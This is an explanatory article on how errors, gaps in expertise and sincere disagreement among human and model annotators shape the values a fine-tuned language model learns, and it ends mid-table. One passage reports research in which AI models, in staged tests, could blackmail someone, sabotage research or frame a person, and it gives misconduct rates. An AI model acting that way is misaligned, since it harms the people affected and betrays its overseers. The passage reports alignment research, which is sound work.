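# How noise and disagreement in demonstration data shape the values a model learns

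## Demonstrations, values and the kinds of noise

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Each answer is a demonstration, which can be a paragraph of advice, a solution to a programming problem, or the record of an assistant working through a task with software tools.

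The people and models that write demonstrations make mistakes, differ in what they know, and on some subjects disagree for reasons that neither side could fairly call a mistake. If a developer asks several writers whether the law should let a healthy adult sell a kidney, their answers will vary in all three ways, and a model trained on them may then discuss the question with a great many users.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

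Developers call the imitation stage supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability, p(y | x), to any answer y that might follow a prompt x, by multiplying together the probabilities of the answer's successive words. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters so that the demonstrated answers become more probable. Given N pairs of prompts and demonstrations, it minimizes the loss

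L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrations. A word to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss for its answer, and a word with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the words that the model did not expect. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, and none for who wrote it. By the end of this stage, as Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) explain in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, a model has typically learned the right format for a task and shows part of what it is capable of.

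The next stage draws on preference comparisons. In the standard arrangement the fine-tuned model produces two answers to one prompt, and an annotator picks the better. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score r. They usually assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

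Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another is preferred with a probability of about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

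Errors enter demonstrations and comparisons differently. A demonstrator writes the text that the model learns to copy, so a false statement in a demonstration becomes a training target. An annotator comparing two answers can only err by choosing the wrong one. Comparisons also cover only the answers that annotators are shown. If the fine-tuned model rarely argues for kidney sales, annotators who support kidney sales will rarely see such an argument to choose.

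Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as parts of this pipeline. Rewards no longer come from comparisons alone. For Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of automatic checks, written rubrics that a judge model applies, and reward models calibrated to human judgments. Demonstrations still matter, because Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that fine-tuning largely determines the positions a model takes. Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found much the same for the safety behavior of Google's models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*.

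### Who writes the demonstrations

The traditional demonstrator is a crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks through an online platform. *REALM* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning from noisy annotations, describes these workers as uneven in expertise, familiarity with the task and attention. According to the same paper, most pipelines merge the workers' answers by majority vote and discard the record of who gave which answer. Majority voting works for short labels, but when the answers are whole paragraphs, a developer has to pick among them or train on all of them.

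The large laboratories' own documents from 2026 describe a more mixed workforce. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, which covers the model's training and safety, mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, says that OpenAI and its vendors create training data, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office and knowledge work. It also says that three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, generated synthetic data, and that specialized models may write examples for instruction following, safety and other purposes. The summary does not break down the data by author or separate demonstrations from other kinds of data.

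Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and attacking the model to find its weaknesses as jobs for crowdworkers, but not writing demonstrations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists chats from users who have allowed their use, and synthetic text from language models. According to the January 2026 announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself produces some training conversations and responses that follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have.

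*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process at Anthropic. To produce demonstrations of good advice to users in ethical difficulty, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated scenarios from them. Claude then drafted the user's message, reviewed it, wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote that answer with the relevant section in view. The researchers tested fine-tuned models in staged situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The rate of misconduct was about 1% with the full process and 19% without the final rewrite, although the prompts were the same.

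Developers of open models use similar methods. Reflection AI started from real user prompts and generated conversations of 1 to 32 turns between a model and a simulated user. It then removed, among other things, answers in which the model had guessed at recent events instead of admitting it did not know. These conversations made up 15% of the examples in the mixture used to teach its model Beam safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The 0.5% of the mixture that concerned Beam's identity as an AI assistant combined handwritten and generated examples. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model whose developers sampled worked reasoning from their previous model and other open models, kept the samples that passed a filter, and had language models and human specialists check them.

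Annotators today are often language models, which changes the kind of noise in the data. A tired person mistypes one answer, but a model that has learned something false can repeat it in every conversation it writes on the subject, and a judge model that has learned the same thing will not catch it. Human reviewers can miss errors too. Ye and colleagues cite ChatGPT training data that reviewers had passed as flawless but in which a later study found flaws.

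### Values as a distribution of stances

People use the word *values* for many things. Bhatia and colleagues give it a narrow meaning that a researcher can measure. They start from value-laden prompts, which call for a normative judgment. "Should the law allow kidney sales?" is one; "Which countries allow kidney sales?" asks only for facts. Every answer to a value-laden prompt takes a stance on the topic, which is support, neutral or oppose. The stance concerns the topic and not the wording of the question, so a "yes" to a question about stopping immigration counts as opposition to immigration. A model's value on a topic T is the expected distribution of stances s, taken over prompts x on that topic and over the answers y that the model might give:

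v(T) = E[p(s | x, y, T)], for s in {support, neutral, oppose}.

A model whose value on kidney sales is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) supports them in roughly 20% of its answers, takes no side in 50%, and opposes them in 30%.

To estimate these numbers, the researchers drew 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability of each stance in each answer. They then averaged these probabilities over the five answers and over the questions on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

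This measure is coarse. An even split between support and opposition could come from a model that contradicts itself from one answer to the next, or from one that consistently supports kidney sales under some conditions and opposes them under others. The neutral category is also broad, since it can include both refusals to discuss the matter and careful surveys of both sides.

A count of an assistant's choices leaves out its reasons, which can matter more than the choices themselves. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically, and misconduct in their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions that drew out more explicit reasoning about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The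 assistant did the right thing in both sets, so a count of its choices would have shown little difference between them.

The stance a model takes in conversation is also an uncertain guide to how it will act. The same researchers trace the misconduct of the Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough for models that people mainly talked to but not for models that operated tools on their own. Chat training can carry over to tool use, since the demonstrations of ethical advice were also ordinary chat and improved conduct in the tests with tools. But a stance distribution does not reliably predict what a model will do. It is useful because a researcher can count stances in the training data and in the model's answers by the same method, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and compare the two.

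### Five answers to one question

Suppose that a developer puts the kidney question to five demonstrators.

| Demonstrator | Stance on legal sale | What lies behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Oppose | Knows the subject and favors legal sale. Meant to write that the law "should not forbid it" and left out the "not". |
| Ben | Oppose | Believes that nobody can live a normal life with one kidney. Many others in the developer's pool of writers believe it too. |
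| Clara | Neutral | Has never heard that Iran permits paid donation, and writes that there is no experience to judge by. |
| David | Support | Has no view. Wrote down the first argument that came to mind and might have argued the reverse an hour later. |
| Emma | Oppose | Knows the subject as well as Anna does. Holds that a market in organs exploits the poor. |

Of the two people with an informed and considered view, one supports legal sale and one opposes it. But the stance distribution of all these answers is 0.2 support, 0.2 neutral and 0.6 oppose, which looks like a clear majority against.

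Anna's slip is a random error unrelated to the subject of kidneys, and in a large collection similar slips will turn some supporters into opponents and some opponents into supporters. Ben's mistake is a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction, so hiring more writers from the same pool will add more errors like it. Ye and colleagues expect errors like Ben's to dominate when hurried people or weaker models write long answers to hard tasks, because such errors come from failed reasoning or social bias. They warn that older techniques for noisy data, designed largely for randomly flipped labels, may not handle these errors well.

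Clara's answer shows an expertise gap. A transplant surgeon would have written a better one, and the model might have too, since its pretraining data may have covered Iran. If so, fine-tuning on Clara's answer makes the model more likely to write as though it lacked that knowledge.

David's case is harder to classify. Like the outcome of a slip, his answer could have gone either way, but unlike Anna, he had no intended answer for a proofreader to restore. The closest discussion in the literature is about preference data. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means an end in itself), Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) discuss ties, where an annotator has no preference between two answers. A comparison form can include a box for ties, but a request for a written answer usually can't, so David's indifference is recorded as support for the answer he gave.

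Emma legitimately disagrees with the answer that Anna intended. Xu and colleagues define an annotation error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a software fault, and legitimate variation as the result of real ambiguity or differences between people. Legitimate variation is common, at least in preference data. They cite an analysis of two public datasets of comparisons in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error. Ben's case is harder to classify because his reason is relevant and sincere but false. If someone corrected him, he might change his mind or find that he agrees with Emma.

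The training data includes the five answers but not the last column of the table, which researchers can sometimes reconstruct in part. Supervised fine-tuning gives each answer a weight of one fifth in the loss. Which of the five influences affect the trained model, and how strongly?

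## How error is told apart from disagreement

A developer has to know which of the five answers are mistakes before tracing how each one affects a model. Developers often start with an agreement score, the simplest of which is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. In the kidney example, three of the ten pairs agree, because Anna, Ben and Emma all wrote against legal sale. If Anna restored her missing "not", she would agree only with David, and the score would fall to two pairs in ten even though the data had improved.

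More refined scores share this weakness. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard one, equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement among the annotators and E is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. But alpha is calculated only from the answers, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a sincere disagreement when both lead to the same answer.

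The pattern of disagreement carries some extra information. For graded ratings, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index,

O = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid),

where each P is the share of annotators who chose that part of the scale. Suppose four people rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. Ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have the same variance as 2, 2, 4 and 4. The index is 1 for the first set, which has two opposing camps, and 0 for the second, in which nobody chose the low end.

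Even a high index does not establish why annotators chose different labels. In a dataset of offensive language that Zhang and Çöltekin used, five annotators split three to two over a comment criticizing men who call their girlfriends insulting names. The two who marked it offensive may have misunderstood the comment, or they may think repeating the insults is offensive in itself.

Agreement can also mislead, because annotators may choose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted annotators' reasons for their labels into eight types. In one of the datasets, annotators who all chose the same label overlapped in their types of reasoning about as much (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) as those who split evenly between two labels (0.60).

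### Asking annotators to judge their own answers

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected annotators' reasons for their labels in natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The study used labels rather than demonstrations, but the procedure would work for any answer that comes with a reason.

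In the first round, four annotators, made up of master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors, worked separately through 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all the pairs for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

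The researchers then counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approved their own explanation in the second round. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, one chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not $5, and one chose entailment. In the second round, all four accepted the explanations for neutral and rejected the one for entailment. The annotator who had chosen contradiction rejected their own explanation, although two of the others found it reasonable. Both entailment and contradiction therefore counted as errors.

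The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 6% for neutral labels, 20% for entailments and 25% for contradictions. Removing the errors raised agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50, but a great deal of disagreement remained that the annotators stood by. These error rates do not describe labeling in general, because the researchers drew the items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed.

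Self-judgment catches mistakes like Anna's well. One annotator had justified a label with a remark about "the speaker", although the item had no speaker, and later rejected it, as did everyone else. Ben's mistake would probably survive, because he would still believe it a month later. His peers could catch it if they knew better, but peers could also outvote Emma. In practice, the other annotators rejected 92 explanations for neutral labels that their writers still accepted.

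The researchers also tested whether software could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and a random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. The best of the older methods, which trains a small model on the data and flags labels to which it keeps assigning a low probability, put about 24 there. GPT-4, which read the explanations, put 46 there, and a count of the other annotators' approvals put 47. Most of GPT-4's false alarms came from items with several valid labels, so deleting its top 100 would have removed about as much valid disagreement as error. Current models may well do better than GPT-4 did in 2024.

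### Separating the sources of variation

VariErr, as the dataset is called, makes each annotator the authority on their own labels. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed it with other definitions of error. Their framework comes from survey research, in which an answer is an imperfect measurement of something hidden. They model annotator i's label for item j on occasion t as

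Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt).

Here μ_j is the reading of the item that annotators share, and the other four terms are the sources of variation:

- δ_ij is a lasting difference in how this annotator understands or evaluates this item, as with Emma.
- β_j is the difficulty of the item for everybody. A question about "selling" a kidney is harder if it leaves open whether paying a donor's lost wages counts.
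- ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency across items, such as carelessness, strictness or, in Clara's case, a lack of knowledge.
- σ_ijt is noise from the occasion, such as tiredness or Anna's slip.

If every δ is zero, all the annotators are aiming for the same answer. Otherwise, they may be aiming for different answers, and each can still fail to express their own.

The researchers first defined an error as a departure from the consensus. Under this definition, differences among items explained the most variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. They then defined an error as a label that its own author later rejected, and the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for annotators. The same labels therefore point to hard items under the first definition and to unreliable annotators under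 the second. An annotator one standard deviation above average had more than three times the average odds of rejecting their own label, so VariErr's error count depends partly on how ready its four annotators were to change their minds.

Annotators often disagreed about ambiguous items and stood by their labels. In one analysis, their odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on these items as on others, though this figure is probably inflated because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. In the other analysis, the odds that annotators would later reject their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

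Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their final test only partly supports this. The test broke down the variance in annotators' approvals and rejections of one another's explanations. If truths were individual, variance should have been much larger among labelers, and among particular pairs of labeler and judge, than among items. Instead, it was 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labelers and 0.23 for pairs. The largest component, 1.16, came from the judges, some of whom may have been stricter than others. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own work, so some of the variance among pairs may come from people favoring their own reasoning. The researchers also caution that two annotators can agree regularly because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

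### Answers without a settled preference

Even the individual version of this framework assumes that annotators had an answer in mind, and David did not. Survey researchers call an answer like his a non-attitude. They have studied such answers since 1964, when Philip Converse showed that many people gave nearly random replies when asked the same political question months apart. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the feedback used to train language models has the same problem. They distinguish four types of response, illustrated below with scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same exchange with a chatbot on different occasions.

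| Type | Where the answer comes from | Diagnostic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | Repeat the item later. The answer changes, and the content offers no reason for a preference | "Hello", with a polite greeting in reply: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item and keep its meaning. The answer changes | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
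| Measurement artifact | The task confuses or distracts the annotator | Change the order of the options, or look for high scores on obvious failures | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | The answer largely survives changes of time, wording and order, and fits the annotator's related answers | A reply agreeing with a political judgment about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

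These consistency checks won't reveal an annotator who consistently interprets the question differently from others. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass. Finding such a difference requires interviewing annotators or comparing how groups of them respond to many items.

The examples come from PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was near 55%. Of the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

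Those 25 non-attitudes are limited evidence about values because all of them concerned greetings, thanks or factual matters. Only four of the 44 cases had value-laden content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The classification relied on whether a preference about the content seemed plausible, so the method partly produced this pattern.

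The researchers measured the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, but annotators rated it at least 15 points less harmful about 8% of the time. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and someone with different values could dispute some of those decisions.

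### Whether inconsistent raters hold different views

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were neutral noise, removing them would make the ratings more precise without pushing them in any direction. In simulated panels of five annotators, described in an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only annotators from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they included only annotators from the less consistent half.

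Their abstract also mentions a shift of over 13 points in the mean rating, but this is the gap between the two halves. Consistent annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than inconsistent ones did. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Across annotators, inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with the mean harm rating, so less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful.

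The researchers read this as a sign that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too permissive. But the permissive annotators may simply disagree with the others about harm. That depends on what the measure of inconsistency captures. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

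A ratio far below 1 suggests structured preferences, on the researchers' interpretation, and a ratio near 1 suggests weak preferences or none.

One hypothetical rater, A, thinks certain themes are dangerous whatever the request, and rates every prompt about self-harm around 90 and every prompt about privacy around 20. Another, B, thinks information is harmless but detailed instructions are not, so in every theme she rates three prompts out of five at 10 and the other two at 90. A's ratio is close to 0, while B's is close to 1 because her ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole set. Yet B follows a clear principle and might give exactly the same ratings if asked again. She is also more permissive than A about most self-harm prompts, so a filter based on the ratio would remove her for holding a different view.

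Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. Politics, religion, age and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the inconsistent annotators did not belong to a familiar group with its own outlook. However, those traits are a poor substitute for a person's views on harm. The large rating differences between paraphrases also show that some ratings were unstable, though the researchers did not show that the permissive annotators gave them.

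A direct test would give the same annotators the same prompts again. If the permissive ones repeat their ratings, they have a view, but if their ratings change, they may not. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so its data can't show which is true. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the test is cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could test demonstrators in the same way, by asking David for another answer about kidneys a month later. Without such tests, removing inconsistent annotators risks removing a minority opinion. The researchers say it is still an open question whether removing them even produces a better reward model.

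### What behavior alone cannot settle

Better statistics might seem able to recover what annotators really think, at least with enough data. For preference comparisons, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows why more votes may not help. He models the log-odds that an annotator chooses one answer over another as

ℓ = η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default habit, such as favoring longer answers. A vote of 52.5% to 47.5% corresponds to ℓ = 0.1. The two answers may be nearly equal in value (Δ = 0.1, β = 1), or very different in a way that few people notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.05). The winning answer may even be much worse (Δ = −2, β = 0.05), with a habit of η = 0.2 making up the difference. All three explanations fit the votes exactly, and a million further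 votes of the same kind would fit them too.

The general form of the problem is older. Armstrong and Mindermann considered it for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out people's goals from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), they represent a person's behavior π as the product of two hidden things, a set of values R and a "planner" p that turns values into actions, so that π = p(R). The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π. Suppose that someone always writes against kidney sales:

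- She opposes them, and writes what she believes.
- She favors them, and writes the reverse of what she believes.

Both accounts predict every word Anna writes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any values, some planner turns those values into that behavior, since a planner can ignore the values and produce the behavior regardless. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. Asking Anna again would expose her slip, because it happened only once, but not an error she made every time.

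The paper's main contribution is to show that an observer cannot rule out the second account, absurd as it may seem, just by preferring the simpler one. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of values and planner. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs describe a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, a person who wants exactly whatever she does and never errs, or a person who wants the opposite and always fails.

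A believable account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is an argument rather than a proof, and the whole result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

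The observer cannot identify mistakes just by asking people which of their answers were wrong, because the replies are more behavior, which could again reflect either values or error. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. Yet people routinely judge one another's errors and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions.

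### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

The methods in this section all rely on assumptions about how error differs from disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues assume that a person's second judgment is closer to what they mean than the first. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a real preference is mostly stable. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability are usually built on the assumption that every item has one true answer. These are reasonable starting points, but a developer should know which one a dataset depends on.

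A stronger assumption fixes the planner in advance. Many researchers assume people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and err at random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, an observer can recover a person's values up to an amount that depends only on the situation. For single answers to single questions, that amount is a constant for each question, so it does not affect which answer the person likes best. The assumption works well for Anna but fails for Ben, whose error is systematic, because the observer would count his misconception as one of his values.

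Sometimes a developer knows a person's goal but not their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, who presumably wants to win. With some limits on the form of the player's beliefs, the player's choices then reveal what he or she expects to happen. Similarly, if a developer knew that Ben cared only about donors' health, his opposition to kidney sales would reveal a false belief about living with one kidney. On contested moral questions, though, the developer is usually trying to find out what the person's goal is.

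The remaining method is to change the situation and watch what people do. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time and the user mistakes half of the failures for successes. She then sees success 80% of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often. An observer who sees only her choices can only guess which of the two she is.

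If the observer forces a long run of failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because her belief that it works leads her to discount the failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run distinguishes the two almost perfectly if the user starts out confident. The test can fail when the bias does not depend on belief. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but always recognizes failures reacts to the run just as an unbiased user does. The proof also assumes that the user learns correctly from what she perceives, so the experiment supplements the normative assumptions rather than replacing them.

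A developer could try something similar with Ben by showing him good evidence about the health of kidney donors. If he then supports legal kidney sales, his first answer rested on a mistake. If he still opposes them, he may share Emma's objection or he may not have believed the evidence, so the developer would have to ask him why.

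## What a model learns from a mixture of demonstrators

A developer who can't question Ben will probably train on all five kidney answers unchanged. What the model learns from them then depends on the fine-tuning loss.

Suppose that k demonstrators share the prompts at random, and that demonstrator i gives answer y to prompt x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The training data then follow the average of the demonstrators,

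f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).

Take a prompt with two possible answers. Let a be the average share of demonstrators' answers that go to the first one, and p the probability that the model gives it. With plenty of data, the loss on this prompt is

L(p) = −a · log p − (1 − a) · log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −a/p + (1 − a)/(1 − p), is zero only where p = a, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as its demonstrators do on average. The same holds for any number of possible answers.

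In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this to derive a limit on the quality of the model's answers. If every answer has a quality score, the model's expected score is the mean of its demonstrators' scores, so it can't beat the best demonstrator unless it favors its more likely answers when it writes. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any distribution, and demonstrators who all answer the same kinds of prompts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) drops the last assumption and gives each demonstrator a separate distribution of prompts. Someone who writes most of the answers about transplants then dominates the average on that topic but may have no influence on the average for tax law.

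The model averages probabilities rather than blending opinions. An ideal model trained on the five kidney answers would reproduce their split, supporting legal sale outright in one answer out of five, instead of settling on mild opposition.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose three demonstrators answer a factual question with one right and one wrong answer. The first is right 90% of the time, and the other two toss a coin. A model trained on their answers learns their average accuracy, 0.63, so it will be right less often than the expert but still more often than not. Copying the expert would increase the model's loss from 0.66 at p = 0.63 to 0.91 at p = 0.9, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

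If the other two demonstrators share a misconception and are right only 10% of the time, the accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 average to 0.37, so the wrong answer is more common. Adding more coin-tossers to the first group would bring its average closer to 0.5 but never below it, while adding more people with the misconception to the second group would bring its average closer to 0.1.

Slips behave like coin-tossing. If a true share q of the demonstrators intend an answer, and each of them accidentally writes the opposite with probability ε, the share in the data is

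ε + (1 − 2ε) · q.

The distance from an even split shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, but the more popular answer remains in the majority as long as ε is below one half.

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose that 60% of a pool of writers would support legal kidney sales if they knew the facts, and 40% would oppose them. A slip rate of 10% lowers support in the data to 58%. If Ben's misconception instead leads a quarter of the would-be supporters to write against sales, support falls to 45% and opposition becomes the majority position.

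*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how much the location of errors matters for a model that answers questions about images and trains on material it produces itself. Several existing self-training methods reward the answer that the model gives most often. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, the model tended to reply "unanswerable", and with one of these methods that was the most frequent answer in 99.2% of training steps.

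In the researchers' method, the model first chooses an answer and then makes an image to match it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 12% of the resulting training answers to be wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for four rival methods. The rivals' errors were also concentrated where they did the most harm, on questions that the model already got wrong. Their training answers were wrong 22 to 79 percentage points more often on those questions than on ones it got right, while the new method's were wrong 6.5 points less often. The new method corrected 14.4% of the model's initial mistakes, compared with 9.3% for the best rival, and each made 2.0% of the initially right answers wrong. The new method's lower overall error rate probably explains part of this advantage.

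### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the rate of random flips can correct for them. If flips affect 20% of answers and 74% of the recorded answers are "yes", then 0.74 = 0.2 + 0.6q, so the true share of "yes" answers, q, is 0.90. The rate matters a good deal, since the same 74% would imply a true share of 0.80 if flips affected only 10% of answers.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) builds this calculation into training, under the name of loss correction. The method uses a table, called a transition matrix, of the probabilities that each true label ends up recorded as each other label. There are two versions:

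- Forward correction passes the model's prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the data. A prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.74, which matches the recorded labels, so the model has no reason to move away from 0.90.
- Backward correction applies the inverse of the matrix to the loss. With 20% flips, an example labeled "yes" contributes 1.33 times the loss for "yes" minus 0.33 times the loss for "no".

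Forward and backward correction both lead to the right answer with unlimited data, but forward correction often works better in practice. One possible reason is that the weights in backward correction can become very large. When 45% of labels are flipped, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5.

Developers rarely know the matrix in advance. They usually train a model without correction and estimate the matrix from its predicted probabilities, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The estimate can be poor. On a very noisy image dataset with only 500 pictures per category, estimating the matrix removed most of the benefit of the correction.

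A more basic problem arises when errors depend on content. Suppose the error rate is 5% on three quarters of the questions and 65% on the rest, where a misconception is common. The overall rate is still 20%. If the true share is 0.90 everywhere, the recorded share is 0.86 on the first group and 0.38 on the second. Correcting for 20% flips turns 0.86 into 1.10, which is impossible, and 0.38 into 0.30, which is even further from 0.90. The 2016 paper left such errors as an open question. The survey describes a later attempt to estimate a matrix that varies with the item, but this requires some examples whose labels the developer has reason to trust.

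Loss correction also assumes that the minority is mistaken. If 26% of a pool sincerely support kidney sales and the developer wrongly assumes a flip rate of 20%, the correction will shrink their share to 10%. It is also unclear how to apply the method to demonstrations several paragraphs long, because a transition matrix needs a fixed list of possible answers.

### What corrupted data does to real models

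The averaging argument describes an ideal model with unlimited data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) tested three real models, all old by current standards: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They used 10,000 training examples for each of the first two tasks and 20,000 for translation, and corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of them.

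In one condition, the researchers replaced the demonstrated answer with the opposite label for reviews, the answer to a different question for question answering, and an unrelated French sentence for translation. In the others, they added typing or grammatical errors to the prompt. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on clean test data, which measure accuracy for reviews and overlap with the correct text for the other two tasks.

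| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% | 40% | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
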